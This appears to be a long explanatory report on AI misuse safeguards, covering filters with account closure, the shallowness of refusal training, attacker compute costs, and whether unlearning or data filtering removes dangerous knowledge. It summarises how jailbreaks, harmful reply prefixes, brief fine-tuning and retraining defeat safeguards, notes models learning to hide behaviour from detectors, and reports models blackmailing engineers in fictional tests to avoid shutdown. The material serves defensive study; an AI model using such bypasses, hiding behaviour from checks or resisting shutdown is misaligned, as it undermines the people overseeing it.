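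Steering column locks are a good example, because countries introduced them in different ways. West Germany began to require them in 1961. About ten years later, British manufacturers agreed to fit them, but only to new cars, so a thief could still choose an older one. A Home Office study from the 1970s examined whether the locks reduced theft or merely moved it. Barry Webb, a Home Office researcher who later compared Germany, Britain and the United States, concluded that the locks had helped to control theft for long periods in all three, especially theft for temporary use. The results depended on how fast the locks spread through each country's vehicles and on what unprotected vehicles were available. The UK government's *Reducing criminal opportunity* concludes that the locks slowed the rise in theft without stopping it, and that electronic immobilisers were the most important devices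 in the second wave that followed.

A shop that stops accepting cash passes the test for its till, because a robber who gets past every lock and guard finds no money there. *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, a 2024 proposal from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, starts the same way. The developer would leave certain biological data out of a general model's training, then verify that the model knows little biology. The prison fails the test because the prisoners still have their tools and somewhere to dig.

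Some displacement is a poor reason to dismiss a measure. The POP Center, which publishes research on policing, cites a 2008 review of crime prevention projects. Displacement appeared in 26% of the cases where researchers looked for it. In 27% they found the reverse, an improvement in places or crimes that the project hadn't covered. Where displacement did occur, it was usually smaller than the project's gain.

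These figures are encouraging when the thieves are people who act on impulse or tire easily. They don't carry over to a model that can search for another route with almost no effort, for which the prison example is probably a better guide than the car park one.

### Selection

Developers can use a safety check to find out how a model behaves, and also to decide how to train it or which version to keep. The second use can make the check less reliable for the first. For example, suppose a detector catches 90% of bad actions, and a model takes 100 bad actions in every 1,000. The developer then trains the model to avoid whatever the detector flags. The table shows two possible results.

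| | Bad actions per 1,000 | Flagged by the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 90 |
| After training, if the model drops the flagged behaviour | 10 | 0 |
| After training, if the model learns to hide it | 100 | 0 |

The detector reads zero either way, so the developer needs another check, one that wasn't used in training, to learn which has happened. Clymer and colleagues apply this to safeguards against users. The developer they describe doesn't train on the red team's requests, except to patch a discovered jailbreak, because the safeguards might otherwise work only against those testers.

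A sound proof checker passes the test. A program can submit a million attempted proofs and learn from every rejection, but any proof the checker accepts is still correct because it examines every step. The detector fails if the model learns to hide. Most checks on a model's behaviour resemble the detector because they look for signs of what people care about and can't examine it directly.

A check used in training can still reduce harm. In the middle row of the table, training with the detector removed 90% of the harm, even though the detector misses all the remaining bad actions. Buck Shlegeris's point that training isn't trying to beat anybody applies here. The value of such a check depends on how often training leads to hiding, which a developer can only learn by measuring it.

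A reserve check can also become less protective with repeated use. Suppose a bad model has a 5% chance of passing it, and a developer trains and tests a new model each time one fails. If 20 models in a row are bad, the chance that at least one of them passes is 64%. The developer never trained on the reserve check, but still used it to choose a model.

### Repair

A failure is repairable if

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{fix}} < t_{\text{harm}},$$

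where $t_{\text{harm}}$ is the time from the failure to harm that nobody can undo. Clymer and colleagues simulate a case in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes all of a model's safeguards useless. The amateurs in their example need months to do large-scale harm, so the risk takes three months to rise above the level that the developer accepts. A developer that needs one month to respond, if necessary by cutting off access, passes the test. Both numbers are illustrative. If the jailbreak let someone do the same harm in a few days, the same developer would fail, and Clymer and colleagues leave such fast threats as an open question.

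The defender can change either side of the inequality. Schneier assumed that every system will eventually be attacked successfully, and wanted designers to contain the damage as well as detect it. For example, a thief who finds the key to one file shouldn't be able to read the whole disk. He also warned that if a repaired system still has to work with older ones, an attacker may be able to force it back to the flawed version.

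Models whose weights are public fail this test. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own computer. The online essay *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* points out that a developer can monitor users of a model it hosts or revoke their access, but largely loses these powers once it releases the weights. People may also train the safeguards out of their copies. If the developer discovers a dangerous flaw after release, it may have no way to fix it in the copies people already have.

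A record of quick repairs can mislead because it includes only the failures that somebody noticed. A company that fixed ten flaws within a day each but never found an eleventh would still report an average repair time of a day or less. Pace warned in *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* that a powerful adversary may already be inside the system by the time anyone notices the attack. Clymer and colleagues recommend that developers practise their response before release. A drill is more informative if the people watching for attacks don't know when it will happen, since it then measures how long they take to notice.

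### Two filters and a closed account

To see how the tests work together, suppose Filter A and Filter B each stop 99% of a fixed list of attacks. A buyer comparing test reports would see no difference. Once attackers learn both designs, an attempt succeeds 60% of the time against Filter A and 1% of the time against Filter B. By the measure of disclosure above, Filter A has kept about 40% of its protection and Filter B has kept all of it.

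Filter B still does badly on effort if attackers can try as often as they like. The chance that at least one of 300 attempts succeeds is

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 95\%.$$

A program can make 300 attempts in an afternoon. Against Filter A, four attempts are enough for a 97% chance.

Now suppose that each failed attempt closes the attacker's account with probability one half. Let $p$ be the chance that an attempt succeeds, $c$ the chance that a failure closes the account, and $s$ the chance of success before the account closes. The attacker either succeeds at once or fails, keeps the account with probability $1-c$, and is back where they started:

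$$s = p + (1-p)(1-c)\,s, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s = \frac{p}{p + c(1-p)}.$$

For Filter B this gives $0.01/0.505$, or about 2%. For Filter A it gives $0.6/0.8$, or 75%.

| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt, fixed list | 1% | 1% |
| Success per attempt, design known | 60% | 1% |
| Success within 300 attempts | Almost 100% | 95% |
| Success per account, with closure | 75% | 2% |
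| Average number of accounts needed | 1.3 | 50.5 |

Detection turned Filter B from a weak barrier into a real one without improving the filter itself. Detection limits an attacker to about two attempts per account, which is too few against a filter that stops 99 in 100 attempts but plenty against one that stops 40 in 100.

All of this depends on the price of an account. The attacker still needs 100 attempts on average to beat Filter B, and now has to spread them over about 50 accounts. With 150 accounts, the chance of success is back to 95%. Those accounts cost \$150 in total if each requires only a \$1 email address, or \$150,000 if each requires a \$1,000 false identity. At \$1,000 an account, an attacker with \$30,000, the upper limit for an amateur in Clymer and colleagues' example, can still buy 30 accounts and has a 45% chance of success. At \$10,000 an account, the same attacker can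 buy only three and has about a 6% chance.

Developers can measure the filter separately from how hard it is to get a new account, as Clymer and colleagues propose. In their main test, the developer tells red team members when they would have lost an account and adds time to their score instead of closing it. A different team tests how hard it is to get past the identity checks and open another account, and that result determines how much time to add.

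Closing accounts also hurts honest users. If the filter wrongly blocks one innocent request in 1,000, and each block closes the account with probability one half, an honest user who makes 1,000 requests a year has a 39% chance of losing their account that year. Redwood Research's proposal deals with this by having human experts review the most suspicious 0.1% of requests before anyone is banned.

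In the example, one harmful answer counts as success. If an attacker needs many answers, repetition works against them. Redwood Research supposes that building a biological weapon takes 100 requests and that monitoring catches each one with a probability of only 5%. The chance of catching the attacker before the end is

$$1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 99.4\%.$$

If ten requests were enough, the chance of detection would be only 40%. The calculation also assumes that the requests are independent, but an attacker who found one wording that the monitors always miss could use it 100 times. The proposal therefore includes several different monitors and a red team that has to get about 50 varied requests past them.

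With enough attackers, one may succeed by chance. If 200 people each had a 0.6% chance of finishing unnoticed, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 70%. Redwood Research proposes tracking how many attackers get caught. If the FBI had more than three open investigations into attempts to build biological weapons with the company's models, the company would have to shut down the biology service or make its monitoring much more reliable.

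## Refusal training and the attacker's effort

Before safety training, a language model answers most harmful requests. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 such requests to a Llama model and a Gemma model. Without safety training, the models gave harmful answers to 69% and 85% of the requests, respectively. The safety-trained versions did so for 0% and 2%. Those are excellent results against people who simply ask, but an attacker rewords the request, so the value of refusal training depends on whether a model also refuses requests unlike the ones it was trained on.

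### How a model learns to refuse

Developers start by collecting harmful requests, such as one for instructions on breaking into a house, and pairing each with a good refusal. Training on these pairs makes a refusal the model's most likely reply to similar requests. Developers also include harmless questions with helpful answers, because otherwise the model may start refusing those questions too.

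In preference training, the model writes its own replies and a judge scores or compares them. The judge may be a person or a second model trained to predict people's ratings. Training then makes the replies the judge prefers more likely. Recognising a good refusal is easier than writing one, but the model learns whatever the judge rewards.

Many developers also collect attacks that have worked, pair them with refusals and train on the pairs. The model may learn to recognise either what a request is for or just the wording of those attacks. Either would give it a perfect score on the collected attacks, so that score doesn't show which it has learned.

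### Image classifiers that hid their mistakes

Researchers met this problem earlier with programs that label pictures, which can make mistakes after a change too small for a person to see. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference that year. The papers on all nine reported good results against attackers who knew the defence. Seven of the defences disrupted the calculation that attackers use to look for damaging changes, so the search failed even though such changes still existed. Athalye and colleagues adapted the search to each of the seven and defeated six completely and one partly, within the limits each paper had set for the attacker.

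They also listed signs that a defence only makes its mistakes harder to find. For example, an attacker who can see inside the classifier should do at least as well as one who can't. If the better-informed attacker does worse in a test, their search is probably broken.

The other two defences trained the classifier on attacks. The better one searched for fresh attacks throughout training. Its designers looked for the weights $\theta$ that solve

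$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{\delta \in \Delta}\, \ell(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)\Bigr],$$

where $x$ is a picture, $y$ its correct label, $\Delta$ the set of changes an attacker may make, and $\ell$ the size of the error. The inner maximum stands for an attacker who finds the worst change to each picture, and the developer trains against whatever that attacker finds. On a collection of small photographs, the classifier still labelled 47% correctly under attack. An ordinary classifier gets 95% right when nobody is attacking it. The other defence used a weaker search along with attacks prepared in advance against a different model. It kept only 15%, although its attackers could change each picture only half as much.

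The pattern recurred in language models when Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to break most of 12 published defences. They argue that training on a fixed set of attacks fails because real attackers keep using attacks outside that set. They think only training that keeps searching for new attacks has produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack it searches for.

That search is much harder to set up for language, because nobody has written down the set of all the ways to ask for something. With a picture, $\Delta$ can be every change that alters no pixel by more than about 3% of the brightness range, and a program can search that set well.

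### Refusals in the first few words

Qi and colleagues found that refusals are fragile partly because safety training could get nearly all of its measured effect by changing a few opening words. A model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. The safety-trained Llama model began 96% of its replies to the harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the experimenters began the reply with "I apologize, but I cannot" and had the version without safety training continue it, that version's rate of harmful answers fell from 69% to 2%. The model had presumably learned from ordinary text that people who start a sentence that way rarely go on to help.

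A comparison of the models' probabilities suggested that this is roughly what had happened. The versions with and without safety training differed greatly over the first few tokens of a harmful reply and much less after that. To see why this matters, write $h_1, \dots, h_n$ for the tokens of a harmful reply to a request $x$. The chance that the model writes the whole reply is

$$P(h_1,\dots,h_n \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x)\cdot P(h_2,\dots,h_n \mid x, h_1).$$

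Suppose training cuts the first factor to 0.001 and leaves the second at 0.9. The model will almost never write the harmful reply on its own, so it passes an ordinary test. But if anything gets it past the first token, it continues the harmful reply 90% of the time. In the real Llama model, when a reply began with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the rest was harmful in 42% of cases, rising to 57% with the first 40 tokens.

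The usual training does little to correct this. People who write example refusals don't begin by helping and then change their minds. In preference training, the judge sees only what the model writes, so if the model always opens with a refusal, the judge never sees how it would continue after starting to help.

Qi and colleagues therefore made the missing examples. They used 256 harmful requests, began many of the replies with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer, and trained the model to break off and refuse. The 42% success rate fell to 3%, and the 57% rate fell to under 5%. Success rates also fell for two types of attack that the examples didn't imitate, from 37% to 18% for one and from 55% to 11% for the other. The model's usefulness on ordinary tasks hardly changed. This is good evidence that training aimed at a cause can carry over to other attacks, although the researchers tested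 only existing attacks, not new ones designed for the improved model.

Later work has looked for the cause of this shallowness. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes it to uneven training signal across tokens. An early token influences every later one and so receives signal from all of them, while a late token receives little beyond its own. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes it to models' tendency to stay consistent with what they have already written, and suggests that this tendency creates weaknesses beyond the opening words.

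Newer papers also propose repairs. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), training in stages suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly as standard preference training, and the gain was nearly as large between the 20th and 100th tokens. *ShallowDefend* (2026), which appeared in October and still calls current safety training shallow, has the model assess a request and commit to a decision before it replies. This also made the reply safer, but the reply's safety changed when the experimenters overwrote the decision, so attackers may start to target the decision. *SafeThinker* (2026) reports a 0% success rate for existing attacks on one Llama model, but most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had initially reported similar figures.

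None of these repairs removes harmful knowledge from the model. Qi and colleagues gave the safety-trained Llama model a little further training on harmful examples, and after six steps its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 88%. Six steps are far too few to teach a model much about weapons or fraud, so it must have had most of the knowledge already. The model with the improved refusals was still vulnerable to further training of this kind. A company that offers further training as a service can restrict how much it changes the first few tokens of the model's answers. In one test, this restriction held the rate of harmful answers to 5%, compared with 89% after unrestricted training, but somebody with their own copy of the weights can leave the restriction out.

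*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal activity differs between harmful and harmless replies even deep into the reply, and that the difference grows clearer as the reply gets longer. A model can therefore continue a harmful reply even when its internal activity marks the reply as harmful. If training could make the model stop in response to that signal, a harmful start would matter less, though the model would still contain the harmful knowledge.

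### The attacker's computing bill

Ehghaghi and colleagues measured the robustness of ten open models, with between 0.5 and 8 billion weights, by how much computation an attacker uses. They ran three published attack methods on 200 harmful requests from one standard collection and 100 from another. Each attack had up to ten tries, and another model judged the replies. They repeated everything ten times with different random choices.

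Four of the ten were successive stages in the training of one model, Tulu 3. The table gives results for the 200 requests.

| Stage of training | Computing for 50% success, cheapest method (trillion operations) | Success within ten tries, cheapest method | Success within ten tries, costliest method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 9 | 100% | 100% |
| After example replies | 52 | 50% | 31% |
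| After preference training | 41 | 67% | 52% |
| After rewards for checkable answers | 26 | 90% | 54% |

After the model learned from example replies, it took more than five times as much effort to attack, but the two later training stages erased over half of that gain. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the preference data contained too few attacks, and that the last stage may have made careful refusals a lower priority by rewarding answers only as right or wrong. If a developer tested the model after the first stage and released it after the last, the safety report would overstate how hard the released model is to attack.

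All of these costs are tiny, even after refusal training multiplied the attacker's bill by five. A run of 200 requests with either of the two cheaper methods took between half an hour and an hour on one graphics processor, or 9 to 18 seconds per request. If the processor rents for \$1 an hour, each request costs at most half a cent. The most expensive method took up to ten hours, or about five cents per request.

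Larger models seem to take more computing to attack, partly because the computing needed to run a model grows with its size. Between the smallest and largest versions of the Qwen2.5 model, the computing needed for 50% success rose 20-fold for the attack method that needed the most and 2.8-fold for the one that needed the least. The largest version is 14 times the size of the smallest, so most of the 20-fold rise would have happened even if both had taken the same number of tries.

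Extra safety training can also shift a model's weakness from one attack method to another. In another model, Qwen3-4B, it lowered the success rate within ten tries from 98% to 75% for the method needing the second-most compute, but raised it from 36% to 67% for the method needing the most. Ehghaghi and colleagues think this happened because the safety training included only attacks in ordinary language. The compute needed for the least demanding method, which matters most, rose only from 21 to 25 trillion operations. The safety-trained model also took about five times as much compute to attack on harassment as on cybercrime, a difference that doesn't show in its overall score.

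An attacker can also search for attacks on a different model. Attacks prepared on one open model worked on another for 15% of requests, and using more computing power soon stopped raising that rate. The rate is low, but the target's developer can't see the preparation.

The three methods didn't adapt to each model's defences, and ten tries is not many, so attacking these models may take even less effort than the figures suggest. The figures don't show how much effort it takes to attack the largest commercial models, which usually have filters as well.

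### Training on cases and training on reasons

Whether safety training carries over to new situations matters even when nobody is attacking. In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traced this behavior in Anthropic's Claude models mainly to a gap in their safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations, while the tests had the model acting on its own with software tools. In the tests, the model seemed to fall back on what it had learned about AIs from ordinary text, including science fiction.

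Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in dilemmas similar to those in the tests reduced misbehaviour, averaged over three tests, only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this material it fell to about 1%. But training on cases like those in the tests didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate audits of other situations.

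Kutasov and colleagues then tried training on conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and asks the AI for advice. The AI has no decision of its own to make, so these conversations barely resemble the test. Yet 3 million tokens of advice improved the test result as much as 85 million tokens of test-like cases. The resulting model also had the best overall score in an automated audit of several experimental models. The improvement depended on the quality of the advice. When they left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why), the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training.

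Developers can therefore tell a patch from something deeper by training on one kind of situation and testing on a very different one. In Stuart Armstrong's cleaning robot example, training on the test-like cases would be like forbidding the robot to break blue vases, while training on the advice would be closer to explaining why people want their vases whole. Kutasov and colleagues still think it sensible to train directly against a narrow problem, such as one particular jailbreak, but not when the test represents a much broader failure.

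When a model passes a test very different from its training, the training has affected something the two situations have in common, but the result doesn't show what that is. A model that had acquired better values would pass, and so might one that had learned to recognise an ethical dilemma and respond as its developers hoped. Also, no one in these experiments was searching for a situation in which the training would fail.

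Other evidence on carry-over is mixed. Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, which cut its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the benefits of such documents survived later training. But OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that, in realistic tests of a similar method, a model trained on documents about aligned AIs scored about the same as one trained on documents about misaligned AIs. The companies used different models, documents and tests, so both results may be right, but a developer can't assume that a method will carry over just because it did elsewhere.

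Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey works at Anthropic and was writing seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, with experience of newer models. This is compatible with the earlier paper, in which Kutasov and colleagues also found that the most obvious training didn't generalize. Together, the two accounts suggest that the advice result is an exception, and that developers should presume new safety training is narrow until a test far from the training situations shows otherwise. The problem may get harder as models improve. Reece (2026), in *Alignment and distrust*, quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who calls generalization the "fundamental challenge" of alignment because smarter machines meet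 situations less and less like their training.

### Refusal training on the five tests

Refusal training on a fixed list of attacks holds up poorly when its design is disclosed. Attackers hardly need to see the design, because anyone who can use the model can find out what it refuses. Training that searches for new attacks keeps more of its value, as the image classifier with 47% accuracy did, but mainly against the kind of attack it searched for.

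Refusal training stops people who ask once or twice and then give up, but not anyone more persistent. Nasr and colleagues distinguish a problem as hard as breaking a cipher from one that a cluster of processors can solve in a day. The attacks that Ehghaghi and colleagues measured took far less computation than a single processor does in a day.

The result on selection depends on whether developers keep some tests out of training. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on dilemmas like the blackmail test, had a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the broader methods. Anthropic could see this only because it also had tests that differed from the training dilemmas.

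The greatest strength of refusal training is that developers can repair it, provided that they host the model. Fixes can be quick to try. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents reduced ten alignment failures, and training a model with each method took only about 30 minutes on one processor. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours. But a developer has to learn of a jailbreak before training against it.

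Refusal training fails the removal test completely. It was not meant to remove knowledge from a model, and even when a refusal holds through the whole reply, the knowledge remains available to anyone who can bypass the refusal or remove it with further training.

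## Unlearning and whether dangerous knowledge is removed or hidden

Unlearning is meant to remove the dangerous knowledge that refusal training leaves in place. Most methods applied to a finished model have turned out to hide the knowledge instead. Leaving it out of the training data does remove it, but someone with the missing texts can sometimes restore it with less than \$100 of computing.

The usual benchmark is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a public set of multiple-choice questions with four options each. Specialists wrote its 1,273 biology questions to be close to dangerous knowledge without being dangerous themselves. Random guessing should score about 25%, but *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%. A middling score may therefore reflect only test-taking skill.

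### Ways to make a model forget

A developer starts with two collections of text, one on the subject the model should lose and one on what it should keep. The most direct method penalises correct answers. If $L_{\text{forget}}$ and $L_{\text{retain}}$ are the model's errors on the two collections, training minimises

$$L = -L_{\text{forget}} + L_{\text{retain}}.$$

Putting a minus sign on the training loss for an unwanted subject rewards the model for getting that subject wrong. A gentler version trains the model to give every possible next word the same probability when the subject comes up.

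Another method, RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), scrambles the model's internal representation of the unwanted subject. As a model processes text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers for the next layer to use. When the text is about the unwanted subject, RMU pushes those numbers in a random direction, so the later layers get little usable information. It keeps the numbers as they were for other text.

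Distillation means training one model to imitate another, and developers already use it to make cheaper models. To use it for unlearning, they first alter a model with a method such as RMU, then train a network that starts with random weights to copy the altered model's outputs.

Filtering removes text on a dangerous subject before training, so the model never learns it. The developer has to sort hundreds of millions of documents, and has to train the model again if they later change what to remove.

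Some methods called unlearning don't change the model's weights, but alter its input or its internal activity while it runs. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning, notes that these methods preserve general ability but may leave the underlying knowledge intact. Anyone with a copy of the model can run it without them.

### How to tell hiding from removal

Unlearning can remove dangerous knowledge from a model or only hide it. Questioning the model can't distinguish the two cases, but retraining can. If the knowledge returns after a little retraining on other material, far less than the model would need to learn it from scratch, the model still contained it.

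Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, defined removal strictly. Take a question whose answer nobody could work out, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let $Y$ be the answer, $\theta$ the trained weights and $U$ the unlearning method. The method removes the fact only if the mutual information between the new weights and the answer is zero:

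$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0.$$

In other words, if the organisation had dated from 1949, the weights after unlearning would not be predictably different.

They estimated this with sets of facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of 20th-century events. They applied unlearning to a whole set, retrained the model on 628 of the facts, and tested it on another 157. Since the model couldn't work out the 157 from the 628, any it got right beyond chance must have survived unlearning. They then divided the unlearned model's accuracy by that of the original model after the same retraining. For three methods and three sets of facts that a Llama model had learned in its original training, the ratio was at least 88%.

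That ratio makes recovery look slightly more complete than it is, because guessing earns some marks. If the original model scored 65%, a model with no knowledge would score 25% by guessing, for a ratio of 38%. A ratio of 88% would still mean retraining had closed about four fifths of the gap between guessing and the original score.

Retraining still brought back most of the dates even when the experimenters applied RMU so heavily that the model's accuracy on other questions fell to 25%. Two methods did much better on invented birthdays that the model had only recently learned, with ratios under 35%. Some researchers test unlearning on freshly taught facts, and they may therefore overrate it.

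Deeb and Roger's test can still miss hidden knowledge. If an unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the network, uncovering some facts might not uncover the rest, and the experimenters would wrongly conclude that the rest had been removed.

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, compared unlearning directly with refusal training. They protected the same 7-billion-parameter model in three ways, then briefly retrained each version on a few examples unrelated to the dangerous subject. NPO, in the table, trains a model to avoid unwanted answers.

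| Protection | WMDP biology score | After brief unrelated retraining | Share of lost accuracy regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.4% | – | – |
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% | 92% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% | 66% |
| Refusal training | 27.9% | 57.0% | 80% |

More retraining on unrelated material brought back the rest in all three cases. However, when Łucki and colleagues tried to read the answers from a model's internal activity partway through its calculation, they recovered many from the refusal-trained model but did little better than guessing with the RMU model. RMU seems to stop the model from calling up the knowledge while leaving it in the weights.

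People who can only type questions may also get around unlearning. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that simple rewording of a question could raise a model's accuracy on unlearned material more than tenfold.

Later methods are meant to make the hiding harder to undo. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), retraining on 60 samples of the unwanted material raised an NPO-treated model's score on WMDP biology from 26% to 63%. With the paper's new method added, the score rose to only 36%. That is a clear improvement, but 60 samples is a tiny amount. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known unlearning methods, including some claimed to resist retraining, against much more material. Some slowed the relearning, but only at certain training settings, and none prevented it once the experimenters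 searched the settings properly. The newest methods need the same tests before anyone relies on them.

### A fresh copy of the altered model

Methods that change a finished model often hide the knowledge they were meant to remove, because a model can behave ideally and still have that knowledge. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's outputs on text in both languages, until the two agreed almost perfectly. When they trained both models on Korean, the bilingual one learned much faster, because it still had knowledge of Korean that its outputs had stopped showing.

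A fresh network trained to copy the English-only model learned Korean about as slowly as that model did. The new network started with no knowledge of Korean, and the outputs it copied contained none.

Developers don't normally have a model that never saw the unwanted material, so Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with models altered by ordinary unlearning. Copying such a model into a fresh network slowed relearning substantially, in some cases making it nearly as slow as in a model trained on filtered data. This helped less when the unlearning had left more of the unwanted skill visible in the outputs.

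Training a fresh network is expensive, so they also tried damaging the altered model and repairing it. If $\theta$ are its weights and $N$ is random noise, the copy starts from

$$\theta' = (1-\alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $\alpha$ runs from 0 (no damage) towards 1 (nothing left of the old weights) and $\beta$ sets the strength of the noise. More damage makes the knowledge harder to recover but takes more training to repair. At its strongest setting, this matched the robustness of filtering with 60–80% of the computing, and the developers had to label only 0.01% of the training data.

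Those results come from small models that had learned a language or simple arithmetic. On WMDP, the method still slowed relearning in a 2-billion-weight Gemma model, but the model scored 4.88% lower on a test of general knowledge. Other methods had a similar tradeoff. Lee and colleagues think this happened because they repaired the model too little, using text equal to only 0.015% of its original training data.

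### Leaving the material out

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. Their simplest filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list of biological words, about 8% of the collection. Another version used a small classifier in the last stage of training to check the flagged documents and restore those it classified as harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

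The filtered models scored about as well as guessing on a version of the biology test whose answer choices were harder to exploit, and they showed no loss in unrelated abilities. By the retraining test, filtering removes knowledge. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, over ten times what the best earlier safeguards withstood. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text restored none of the missing knowledge, although it quickly disabled a safeguard that the experimenters had added to a finished model.

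How much filtering training data helps depends on what the filter cuts. An article about growing vegetables in water may mention food poisoning in one sentence. A document-level filter must keep or drop the whole article, while a token-level filter can hide just that sentence. Rathi and Radford (2026) compared the two in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Removing tokens left their largest model as weak on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute, compared with about 1/30 when they removed whole documents.

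Rathi and Radford needed 13 times as much text to restore a model's medical ability after filtering tokens from its training data as after applying RMU, an unlearning method. After filtering whole documents, they needed only 1.5 times as much. O'Brien and colleagues found a far larger advantage from filtering documents, but they studied a narrower subject and compared filtering with different safeguards. Developers therefore can't assume that filtering will generally give a tenfold advantage.

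Another approach keeps the material in training but confines what the model learns from it to a part that developers can delete. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) did this with biology in *Beyond Data Filtering*, using a small model trained on Wikipedia. After they deleted the reserved part, restoring biology to its ordinary level took 92 million tokens of training, compared with 13 million after RMU and 85 to 92 million after filtering. The method slowed training on everything else by about 6%, but it was less affected by labelling mistakes, because unlabelled dangerous text still tended to change the reserved part.

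Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave a model several such parts, including ones for virology and cybersecurity. A company could train one model and switch on the virology part only for a vaccine laboratory. In models of up to 5 billion weights, switching a part off had nearly the same effect as filtering. Their retraining test used only about half a million tokens, and they expect retraining on more tokens to bring back some of the ability.

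### Putting the knowledge back

Removed knowledge can still be easy to relearn. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, October 2026) tested filtering on models that learn from protein sequences as a language model learns from text. The researchers left every viral protein and anything closely related out of the training data. The models became worse at predicting viral proteins and stayed about as good at predicting others. The effect grew with model size, up to 3 billion weights.

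They then retrained the models on the missing sequences. Even the largest recovered for less than \$80 of computing. The model was learning these sequences for the first time, so the knowledge had not been hidden in it. But it had already learned about proteins in general, so it needed less than 1% as much data as its original training.

Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filter of O'Brien and colleagues would also cost under \$100, for an attacker who already has suitable text and knows how to retrain a model. Getting the text may be the harder part. The WMDP data sets and questions cost more than \$200,000 to make, and O'Brien and colleagues think that good retraining material could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require a lot of expert work. As a precaution, they didn't release the text their filter caught. Protein sequences, by contrast, are mostly public.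 The protection from filtering therefore depends heavily on how hard the missing material is to find.

Recovery cost more in the larger protein models, and Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become a substantial obstacle in much larger ones. This needs testing at the size of today's leading models, since a thousandfold increase from \$80 to \$80,000 would stop an amateur but not a government.

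### What a filter can't keep out

A model can use dangerous material that it never learned. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer to each question, the models answered well. A model with a search tool could find such passages itself. The researchers point out that a person with the same tool could read the passage too, which limits the extra harm. This is more reassuring when the danger lies in a single fact than when a capable model can explain and combine many papers.

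Adding a safeguard that disrupts how the model processes the subject made the model fail even when given the passage. No combination of defences stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

A capable model might also work out what the filter removed. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French from phrases scattered through English documents. In the protein experiments, training the filtered model further on measurements of non-viral proteins alone closed 63% of its original gap in predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. An unfiltered model given the same extra training still predicted these effects much better, so the missing data still mattered.

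So far, larger models have lost more from filtering, because unfiltered models improve faster with size on the filtered subject than filtered ones do. This is encouraging, but the language models in these comparisons had at most 5 billion weights, and the experimenters mostly measured how well the models predicted text. They didn't test whether a model that can reason for hours could reconstruct a missing step from ordinary textbooks.

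The hardest choice is what to filter out. Shilov and colleagues report that the biology classifier of O'Brien and colleagues caught 98% of hazardous documents, but that only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. A stricter filter would catch more dangerous text but also remove more useful science. Even the token filter slightly weakened the models on biology, the subject closest to medicine.

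*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) proposes a way to avoid that loss. During training, a marker precedes the hazardous answers, and the model learns to refuse the same questions when the marker is absent. The model can still answer harmless questions on neighbouring subjects. But it retains the hazardous knowledge, so this method is closer to refusal training than to removal.

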